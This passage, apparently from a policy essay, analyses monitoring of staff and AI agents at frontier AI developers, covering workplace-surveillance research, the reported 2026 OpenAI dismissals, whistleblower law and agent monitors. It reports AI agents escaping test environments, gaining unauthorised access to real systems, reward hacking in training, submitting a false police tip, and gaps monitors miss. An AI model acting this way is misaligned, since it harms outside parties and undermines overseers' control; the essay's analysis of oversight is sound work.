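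Monitoring meant to help people isn't always welcome either. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, systems that gave employees feedback on their work were associated with much lower job satisfaction (−0.31) and more stress (0.27) than systems without feedback. Only two samples measured satisfaction and four measured stress, but the results are a reason to doubt that a dashboard showing researchers their own "risk score" would reassure them.

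Ravid and colleagues found that employees had better attitudes when employers were more open about monitoring and when it was less intrusive. A company can explain which systems it records, who reads the records and how long it keeps them, without revealing exactly what triggers an alert. Giving staff a say in the design might also help, since researchers often know better than the security team which files would be valuable to a thief. Siegel, König and Jörg examine whether it does in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*.

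Ravid and colleagues consider monitoring of people's thoughts, feelings or bodily reactions the most intrusive kind, followed by monitoring of their location, and then of their work. The contents of personal email belong to the first group. By this ranking, logging an administrator's commands on a server is much less intrusive than reviewing the same person's private messages or bank statements. In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) surveyed 190 students with jobs and found that those who were closely monitored, including by cameras and recordings of chats and phone calls, tended to be less satisfied with their jobs and less attached to their employers.

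The evidence on singling people out is mostly indirect. The restaurant software monitored every waiter, and most managers avoided confronting those it identified because they feared resentment. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, by contrast, each worker faced a boss who had chosen to restrict them individually. This evidence favours Anthropic's approach of monitoring the weights and recording whoever opens them, which doesn't require a list of people to watch.

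### Would senior researchers react the same way?

Most of this research is on call-centre staff and laboratory volunteers, and Siegel and colleagues call for studies of a wider range of professions. The closest case to a senior researcher may be an airline captain, who is highly skilled and makes important decisions without a manager present. In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe tested in an experiment whether monitoring, targets and other management practices would persuade captains to save fuel. Monitoring and targets worked especially well, job satisfaction did not fall and may have risen, and most captains wanted managers to be more involved.

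So skilled professionals don't necessarily resent monitoring. But captains' fuel use is easy to measure, and they already work with flight recorders and strict procedures. Much of a researcher's work is trying things that fail, which is closer to what the factory workers did behind the curtain. A researcher who expects someone to question every odd experiment may stick to safe ones, and the company wouldn't find out what it had missed.

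The restaurants' success may also be hard to repeat with people who could steal a model. Waiters, like the Brazilian officials who faced more audits, had many chances to steal, while someone who copies the weights may do it only once. An honest researcher also has no income from theft to replace, so there is no reason to expect productivity to rise as it did in the restaurants.

Even a slight fall in productivity could cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, the expected yearly loss from betrayal was $500,000 for an administrator who could copy the weights and $25,000 for a researcher on a single project. Suppose monitoring prevented 22% of that loss, the figure from the restaurants, and each person's work was worth $2 million a year to the company. A fall in productivity of 5.5% for the administrator, or about 0.3% for the researcher, would then cancel the benefit.

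| Employee | Yearly saving from monitoring | Fall in productivity that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | $110,000 | 5.5% |
| Researcher | $5,500 | 0.3% |

Monitoring the administrator could do noticeable harm and still be worthwhile, whereas for the researcher, losing even one working day a year would outweigh the benefit. Although the inputs are guesses, the gap between the two employees depends only on how much damage each could do. Like the earlier allocation model, this result supports concentrating monitoring on the few people who can take the weights.

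Mistakes in monitoring do more damage when staff have outside offers. In the restaurants, known thieves were more likely to quit, whereas an AI company would mostly lose honest researchers. Monitoring may also put off recruits. Ethical Systems describes research by Holt, Lang and Sutton (2017) in which people were less likely to accept a job at a company with a lot of monitoring, and the usual justifications did not improve their view of its ethics. A candidate may find similar monitoring at two frontier developers, but universities and start-ups will often have less.

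## Can closely watched staff still raise safety concerns?

Some staff who dislike monitoring will stay but speak up less. That can be worse for safety than a resignation, because the people who can retrain an unreleased model or read its transcripts are often the first to see it misbehave.

Suppose five engineers notice that a model is cheating on a safety test, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 97%. If fear of dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 41%. If access limits mean only one engineer can see the problem, the same fear cuts the chance of a report from 50% to 10%. Least privilege protects secrets, but it also makes a company rely on fewer people to report problems.

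In a company's records, whistleblowers can be hard to tell apart from spies. Both may open documents unrelated to their current task, talk to outsiders, use an encrypted app and delete their messages. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees are selling secrets to a rival, and 40 others use disappearing messages to discuss safety with outside researchers. Even if an alert flagged only those 42 people, about 5% of them would be selling secrets. Some of the 40 may also be breaking company rules, and an investigator may have to read their messages to find out. The investigator would then learn who criticises the company and what they say.

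### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had co-written a 2025 paper on "monitorability", which is how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and spot dangerous plans in it. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

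OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after a leak inquiry. In early September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a new technique that improved a forthcoming model but made less of its thinking visible. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of design details and tried to trace its source. That month, its security team reportedly called the researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

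Some of the three had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, according to the Journal's 22 October report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company also suspected the three of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. An earlier Journal report had described the recipient as an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

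On 9 October OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026)). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no specifics.

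### What the researchers deny

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the day before. In it, they deny that they were The Information's source and say they don't know who was. They add that the article undermined their work toward an agreement between companies to limit designs that people can't monitor.

Korbak also says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for this kind of investigation while he worked on it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

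In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email account for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages kept appearing among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

If Wang's account is right, an access log would have recorded a safety researcher opening an executive's confidential email, which looks much like spying. Her request to IT and her message to the executive would have been the evidence that she was innocent. If her access had expired automatically, the problem would not have arisen, and no one would have had to judge her motives.

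In their letter, Korbak and colleagues are less concerned with getting their jobs back than with the effect on the staff who remain. They argue that if OpenAI can suddenly dismiss someone for conduct it considered normal a month earlier, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They expect safety staff to then avoid outside experts, even when the company wants them to cooperate. The three also fear that OpenAI will use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

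### What nobody outside can establish

OpenAI has not publicly described the conduct or the information behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell whether Greenblatt received secret designs, a summary without sensitive details, or nothing confidential. The disappearing messages make this harder for everyone, since a deleted chat can't prove a leak or clear the person accused of one. It is also unclear whether the researchers would have been fired just for refusing to unlock their phones.

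The researchers' account is also incomplete. They say they followed the "norms" of the time, but a practice that colleagues tolerated may still have broken a written rule. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. That could refer to the app he used, what he disclosed, or whom he failed to inform. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes statements from both sides, but they don't make clear which.

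Even if OpenAI is right that its reasons had nothing to do with dissent, the dismissals could still frighten other staff. People decide whether to speak up by looking at what seems to have happened to those who already did. A company may have good reasons, such as the employee's privacy, not to publish an employee's misconduct. But it can still publish the rule it was enforcing and when that rule took effect, and OpenAI would have strengthened its case by doing so.

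A hidden recorder found in an executive conference room around the same time probably made the company more suspicious and the staff more anxious. OpenAI had had similar disputes before. In April 2024, it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

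### Warnings before and after

Staff at frontier developers had been asking for protection for years. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", about half of them anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the signatories asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. OpenAI had recently abandoned a policy that threatened the stock of departing employees who didn't cooperate. It responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and safety leaders.

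Having a way to complain doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Βλαχάκης (2026), in *OpenAI*, relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned by email of weak oversight of tests months before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and that management ignored them. If the report is accurate, the company had the warning it needed, and more candour would not have helped unless someone was responsible for responding.

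The dismissals did not stop people from talking to outsiders. Less than eight weeks later, on 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some wanted companies to stop training new models, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

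This is good evidence that close monitoring has not silenced staff completely. It is weaker evidence that they feel free to speak, because an article can't count the people who decided not to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources were also outside the companies. And an employee may go to a journalist because raising the matter at work seems more dangerous, or because they have already tried that and failed.

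The same sources described a debate about keeping the most advanced models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. If developers kept such models internal, customers and independent researchers could no longer find the models' faults, and the public would depend even more on what employees were willing to report.

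### What the law protects

Traditional whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. "A Right to Warn" argues that this leaves out many dangers of AI, because no law yet forbids them. Newer rules also protect people who report some of these dangers.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
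| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a supervisor |
| EU whistleblower directive of 2019 | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public |

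Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is roughly a risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. An employee who reports that a safety test is badly designed may have trouble showing a danger that specific.

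Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 protects a researcher who reports such a danger to the attorney general, but not one who reports it to METR, another outside safety researcher or a newspaper. Balesni's discussions with senior executives might qualify if they concerned a serious enough danger, but his exchanges with people at other companies would not. These provisions also don't cover an administrator whose job doesn't include safety, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager.

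SB 53 helps employees most once a dispute reaches court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason. That standard is demanding, but a company could meet it if the employee really had broken the rules on confidential information. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever used it monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

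The federal bill would extend protection to contractors and to staff in every state. It would also stop employers from using employment contracts to waive these rights or to force disputes into private arbitration. Like SB 53, it would not protect someone who went straight to the press. Senators from both parties introduced the bill, but employees can't rely on it until it becomes law. Federal law already lets someone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That helps a researcher who wants legal advice, but only about conduct that may be illegal.

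The EU directive goes furthest on public disclosure. It can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act within the deadline, usually three months, or who reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. If the employer then penalizes that person, it has to show that it acted for another reason. But the directive doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaches no EU law, and a researcher employed in San Francisco would struggle to rely on it.

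### When an employer may read messages

Whistleblower laws restrict how employers punish staff more than how they investigate them. An employer looking for a leak may therefore discover a protected report, and other laws determine how far it may search.

The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with 45 pages of transcripts that included intimate messages to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for personal use of company resources. By 11 votes to six, the court held that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. He knew the company banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not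 checked whether it had warned him that it might read his messages.

The court did not ban monitoring. It told national courts to examine several points:

- whether the employer warned staff beforehand that it might monitor them, and how
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- whether it had a legitimate reason, which must be stronger for reading messages than for recording that someone sent them
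- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- whether there were safeguards, especially against reading messages without prior warning

An employer need not satisfy every one of these points. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted that a supermarket had secretly filmed its cashiers for ten days, because it reasonably suspected serious theft and the filming was limited. A frontier developer that suspected someone of selling model weights would have at least as strong a reason. But monitoring an employee's phone would be more intrusive than filming a shop floor, because the phone contains conversations with a doctor, a lawyer and a spouse.

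The European cases don't bind an employer in California. State law restricts employers' requests for access to personal accounts, including instant messages, but employers may ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. They may use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding. The rule relies heavily on the employer's own judgement, and an employee whose manager and security chief are both waiting for an answer may not feel able to refuse.

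### Rules on outside contacts

Clear written rules are the simplest remedy, and the one the dismissed researchers asked for. For each project, a company can list the outside organisations involved, what staff may discuss with them, which apps they may use and when the permission ends. General advice to "use good judgement" isn't enough, because some legitimate conversations look like leaks. For example, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks in the summer of 2026 testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR reported vulnerabilities in it. That work required someone to discuss weaknesses in the company's defences with outsiders.

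An approved app could keep an encrypted copy of each conversation, and the copy could only be opened with special permission. This would address the main objection to disappearing messages, which is that they destroy evidence that could prove a leak or clear an innocent researcher. Staff would have less privacy than on Signal, and those who distrust the company may keep using Signal.

Rules can also be used to suppress criticism. If the manager responsible for a model's release must approve every conversation about its safety, that manager can block any criticism of the model. Someone outside the project should decide these requests within a day or two and give a reason for any refusal. A company that tightens its rules should announce the change first and punish only later conduct, except where the employee must have known that the earlier conduct was forbidden.

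### Channels that security staff cannot read

A hotline isn't anonymous if employees have to use it from a laptop that records every website they visit. The hotline should run on equipment outside the company's control and work from a personal phone, and the company should exclude it from network monitoring. Reports could go to a regulator or to an independent ombudsperson who has clearance to discuss secret projects but no role in discipline.

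A thief could also use a reporting channel that security staff can't read to send out company secrets. The company can limit this risk by fixing who receives the reports and accepting only a few pages of text, with supporting files available later through a controlled process. The weights of a large model wouldn't fit in a few pages, but a short description of a valuable training method would, so the recipients need vetting and secure systems.

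Anonymity is weakest for the most privileged staff. If only 20 people can see a model's internal test results, a report that quotes them must have come from one of those 20 or someone they told, and its writing style or timing may reveal who wrote it. For these employees, a promise that the company won't try to identify the author matters more than technical measures to hide their identity. The company should treat breaking that promise as misconduct.

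### Searches, appeals and audits

A company can respond to a suspected leak in stages. It can immediately suspend the person's access to sensitive systems, which limits further damage without anyone reading anything private. It can also ask the person to turn off automatic deletion on their phone. Someone independent of both the security team and the person's managers should approve any search of the phone before it begins.

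The request should give the evidence, name the conversations it concerns and explain why company records aren't enough. An outside examiner could then extract only those conversations, leaving out messages to lawyers, doctors and regulators. Under *Bărbulescu*, this narrow search would be much easier to defend than asking a researcher to hand over an unlocked phone. It might take a day or two longer, which is tolerable once the person has lost access to the weights, but less so if they could still be sending secrets from memory. The approver must therefore be reachable at night as well.

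This safeguard seems the most valuable of the group for staff with deep access, because it would apply before the company has learned anything it could misuse. An appeal comes later and can't make an investigator forget what they have read, but it can correct a mistake. Korbak and colleagues say they had no chance to respond to one of the allegations circulating about them, which concerned a board-level memo. An AI company could give the employee written reasons and a right of reply, as the US clearance system does, suspend them on full pay in the meantime, and let a panel from outside their chain of command hear both sides before a final decision. If evidence is too secret for the employee's own lawyer to see, the company could pay for a lawyer it has cleared.

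Even fair individual decisions can add up to an unfair pattern. Suppose 100 people have access to a sensitive model, ten of them raised safety concerns last year, and the security team investigated six people, including three of the ten. The team investigated 30% of those who raised concerns and about 3% of the others. If it had chosen six people at random, the chance of including three or more of the ten would have been about 1%.

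That would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove retaliation. Safety researchers talk to outside evaluators more than most engineers do, so they may set off more alerts for innocent reasons. An auditor should compare them with colleagues who have similar access and as many outside contacts, such as staff who deal with investors or business partners. The auditor should also check whether the company punishes the same breach equally. If an executive who describes an unreleased model to an investor gets a reminder of the rules, and a researcher who describes it to a safety evaluator gets fired, staff will conclude that the company wants to stop them from talking to evaluators.

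## Should models be watched more closely as they gain access and capability?

A company has to ask for a researcher's phone to read their private messages, but it needs nobody's permission to read what an AI agent wrote while working on the company's own servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have used this freedom to monitor their models far more thoroughly than they have said they monitor their staff, although their monitoring of models has had some large gaps.

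### What OpenAI and Anthropic read

In March 2026, OpenAI described its system for monitoring internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor is a model built with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads the whole session, including the employee's instructions, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, the monitor categorizes anything suspicious, rates its severity and alerts the safety and security teams. Staff see only the sessions it flags.

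In five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of which OpenAI's own testers had set off on purpose. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. No real session reached the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but those cases were probably easier to catch, since employees report what they happen to notice. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in ordinary work.

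OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of this traffic escaped monitoring, mostly in custom or local setups. Even that small share could matter, because engineers with unusual setups are often doing unusual work. At Anthropic, for example, the agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster belonged to an employee whose AI use nobody was logging.

METR, which tested OpenAI's monitoring from the inside that summer, estimated that the system could cover only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). That is much lower than OpenAI's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI counted only coding agents, while METR counted all internal agents running on those models. Still, if those models handled a million sessions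 a day, METR's estimate would leave between 60,000 and 250,000 unmonitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability METR found in its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring actions after the fact from controls that can block them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's most autonomous internal agents work in sealed environments or under a classifier, a program that checks an agent's next action and can block it. Software also reviews changes to infrastructure code before they join the main program. Anthropic therefore already applies tighter controls to agents that act with less human involvement.

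Anthropic's monitoring was weakest during testing. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most of them it used software to review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside partner mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

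Anthropic had the transcripts but did not know everything they contained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They then found a fourth incident, from January.

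Monitors can also stop working without anyone realising. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months, which affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. When a monitor raises few alerts, it may be faulty or there may be little to flag. A developer can find out which by regularly planting a session that the monitor should flag.

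### METR's view of the risk

Outside reviewers have begun to examine how developers supervise their own models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since looked more closely at Anthropic. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue something their developer did not intend) in high-stakes work from "very low" to "low".

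In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

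The review was fairly brief, and METR based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The veto still gave METR some reason to be gentle, so its criticism deserves more weight than its reassurance.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered the danger from models that automate AI research and drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

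Together, the two reviews are a good reason to strengthen monitoring before models become more capable. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do much harm, it will rise as they improve unless something else improves too. Anthropic took most of a year to notice one broken classifier, and it released several models in that time.

### The case for treating a model as an insider

Pistillo and colleagues address their argument to the US government, which has put AI models on classified networks and given more than 1.3 million people access to a military AI platform. They divide insider risk into two elements, authorised access to something important and harmful use of that access. Official definitions generally include harm that an insider causes by accident or while believing the action is right, so a model can meet them whether or not it has anything like a motive.

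In research settings, models have committed sabotage, lied to their overseers and tried to gain unauthorised access. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in such settings doesn't show what a model will do in ordinary use, but they still call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

They want agencies to test each model in the job it will do, monitor it continuously, and block and report harmful actions promptly. Agencies would also decide in advance which behaviour should lead a model to lose its access, and how to contain and review it afterwards. This is close to continuous vetting for people with security clearances, because checks would continue after the model was approved to start work.

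The argument applies easily to frontier developers, whose agents can reach training code and security systems. An altered safety test does the same damage whether an employee or an agent altered it. "Functionally indistinguishable" is a fair description of the possible harm, but not of how a company can find the culprit or what it can do next.

### Where the comparison fails

If an engineer steals a file, the company can lock that engineer's account while the other engineers keep working. But a flaw in a model is usually present in every copy, so stopping one session achieves little if thousands of others are running. Suspending the whole model could halt much of the company's work, so managers will be tempted to wait for more evidence. A developer can make suspension easier by keeping an older model ready to take over the most sensitive jobs.

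Testers can also put copies of a model in the same tempting situation many times and count how often it misbehaves, which they can't do with an employee. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave the same kind of hacking exercise to Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate was probably between 11% and 35%.

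The 21% figure comes from unusual conditions, however. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic has also observed that hacking tests reward persistence in working around obstacles. These conditions make the figure a poor estimate for ordinary coding sessions.

A developer can also undo what a model has learned by going back to an earlier copy. An employer can't do this with an administrator who has become cynical, though it can offer them training. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was earning rewards in training without properly completing its tasks. It discarded three days of training, changed some of the tasks and continued from an earlier copy.

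Announced inspections can deter a person from stealing, but developers have no good reason to assume that a model fears dismissal. Punishing a model in training for what a monitor catches could even teach it to evade the monitor. Anthropic modified its classifier for training runs to avoid creating that incentive. Companies should expect monitoring to help them catch and correct a model's misbehaviour, but shouldn't count on it as a deterrent.

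Developers also have less time to intervene with models than with staff. Linwei Ding took about a year to copy 2,000 pages from Google. An agent with access to the same files could probably read and summarise them in under an hour. OpenAI's 30-minute window for alerts starts only when a session ends, so if an agent does something harmful in the first hour of an eight-hour task, the alert may arrive more than seven hours later.

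Whether such a delay is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. Anthropic's risk report separates reversible dangers from irreversible ones, and monitoring could do the same. An engineer can restore a deleted file or undo a bad code change the next morning, so reviewing those sessions afterwards is often enough. But nobody can recall model weights once they have left the company, so an agent with access to them needs a control that acts before they leave.

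### The employee in the transcript

Recording a model completely can raise privacy problems for its users, because an agent's transcript includes their instructions. OpenAI's monitor reads those instructions too. The model itself has no letters from a spouse, doctor or lawyer that the recording might capture, and no court has given a model a right to privacy.

Engineers who work through agents all day will leave a detailed record of what they tried, asked and got wrong. Some will also ask an agent how to word a complaint about their manager, or whether a safety test looks rigged. If they believe security staff read these questions, they may stop asking them. Monitoring models would then bring back the close reading of staff messages that makes people keep quiet.

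OpenAI limits this by showing people only the flagged sessions. A developer could go further and hide the employee's name until a reviewer decides the session is a real problem. It could also prohibit managers from using the transcripts in pay reviews or leak investigations without independent approval. These limits would barely hinder reviews, because a reviewer can usually judge what an agent did without knowing who asked for it.

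With such limits in place, close monitoring should cost much less for a model than for a person. In the earlier allocation formula, the administrator warranted 3.9 units of monitoring when each unit cost $10,000, including any damage to trust. A model with the same access and the same chance of doing harm would warrant about 8.5 units if each unit cost $100. The model warrants more monitoring because monitoring it costs less, even if it is just as trustworthy as the administrator.

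### Whether models have interests of their own

Some philosophers doubt that developers should monitor models without limit. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that several common safety measures, including surveillance, would raise serious ethical questions if developers used them on people. Nobody knows whether current models have experiences or interests, but Long, Sebo and Sims think the possibility is serious enough that developers should look for measures that are good for both humans and AI systems.

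Surveillance is probably one of the easier measures to defend. Much of the harm it does to people comes from exposing their lives outside work or giving someone else power over their careers, and an agent that spends its whole session fixing a database has no obvious equivalent of either. Monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it acts is harder to defend. Ravid and colleagues ranked monitoring of thoughts and feelings as the most intrusive kind for employees, and if a model did have interests, reading its reasoning might come closest to that.

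A separate argument concerns cooperation and applies even to someone who cares only about human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that an AI system with its own goals has little to gain by cooperating with people who can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, and may have a reason to act against them first. They proposed letting AI systems make contracts and own property. They weren't writing about monitoring, but the same reasoning applies to a model that would face the strictest supervision however well it behaved.

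Anthropic has accepted part of this view. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes the values and character it wants the model to have. In it, the company says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, and promises to give appropriate weight to Claude's interests and to develop ways for Claude to express disagreement. In return, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period, and to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is observing it.

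Trust of this kind needs evidence, and most of the evidence will come from monitoring. A developer that stopped reading transcripts out of respect for a model would lose its best reason for giving that model more freedom. So the argument from cooperation does little to support weaker monitoring of an agent that can change training code today, but it does support publishing criteria for how a model could earn lighter supervision, and then following those criteria.

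It also supports giving models a way to report problems. Pistillo and colleagues list covert whistleblowing by a model among the harms an agency should worry about, because the model might send classified material to an outsider. But a model that reviews test results may be the first to notice that somebody has falsified them. A developer could let models send such concerns to the people who handle staff reports. Models would then have less reason to go outside the company, and the developer would hear about concerns that might be correct.

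### Capability, access or past conduct

Developers could decide how closely to monitor a model based on its capability, its access, or its past behavior. Capability is the most obvious choice, because a stronger model can do more damage with the same permissions. More capable models may also be harder to monitor.

But weak models cause incidents too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects. In October 2026, Fortune and The Business Times reported on one from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the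 two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

If Anthropic had closely monitored only its most capable models, Haiku 4.5 would have received little attention. A connection to a live website with a form made the false tip possible. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, regardless of the model. That prevents a repeat more reliably than reading the transcripts sooner would have.

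Access has practical advantages over capability as a basis for monitoring. A developer knows what permissions it has given an agent but has to estimate the agent's capability from tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish well between models, because the models score too highly. Access can also change from task to task. The same model might draft meeting notes and later repair the training software, and only the second task warrants the closest monitoring.

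Past conduct is better evidence about models than about people, because a model can build up a longer record in two months than an administrator could in a lifetime. Suppose one version of a model runs 50,000 sessions a day with access to training code. After 10,000 sessions without a harmful action, a statistician could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about three in 10,000, which would still allow up to 15 harmful sessions a day. After 60 days and three million clean sessions, the limit would fall to one in a million, or about one harmful session every 20 days.

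But the record has to be accurate, and it covers only what the monitor could recognise. If the monitor catches 60% of harmful sessions, the limit after 60 days rises to about one every 12 days. A clean record in one kind of work may also be weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. Anthropic's risk report treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate possibility. For example, a model that has drafted a million harmless emails might behave differently when it can edit its own safety tests. Each new version also starts with no record of its own, even if its predecessor behaved perfectly.

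A sensible rule would set a minimum amount of monitoring based on a model's access. More capable models, new versions and models that had recently misbehaved would get more than the minimum for their access. A long clean record could reduce monitoring, but never below that minimum. Under this rule, Haiku 4.5 on a live website would get closer monitoring than Mythos 5 working offline on meeting notes.

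### What 20 reviewers can read

Any rule has to work with the reviewers a company has. Suppose agents run a million sessions a day and a monitor flags 0.1% of them. That makes 1,000 flags a day, enough to occupy 20 reviewers if each handles 50. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer would have less than ten minutes for each flag, which is very little time to review a task that may have taken an agent all night.

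Suppose 50,000 of the sessions have access to training code, safeguards or weights, and the other 950,000 are ordinary. If the monitor treats them all alike, about 50 flags will come from the sensitive sessions and 950 from the rest, so reviewers will spend 95% of their time on agents that could do little damage.

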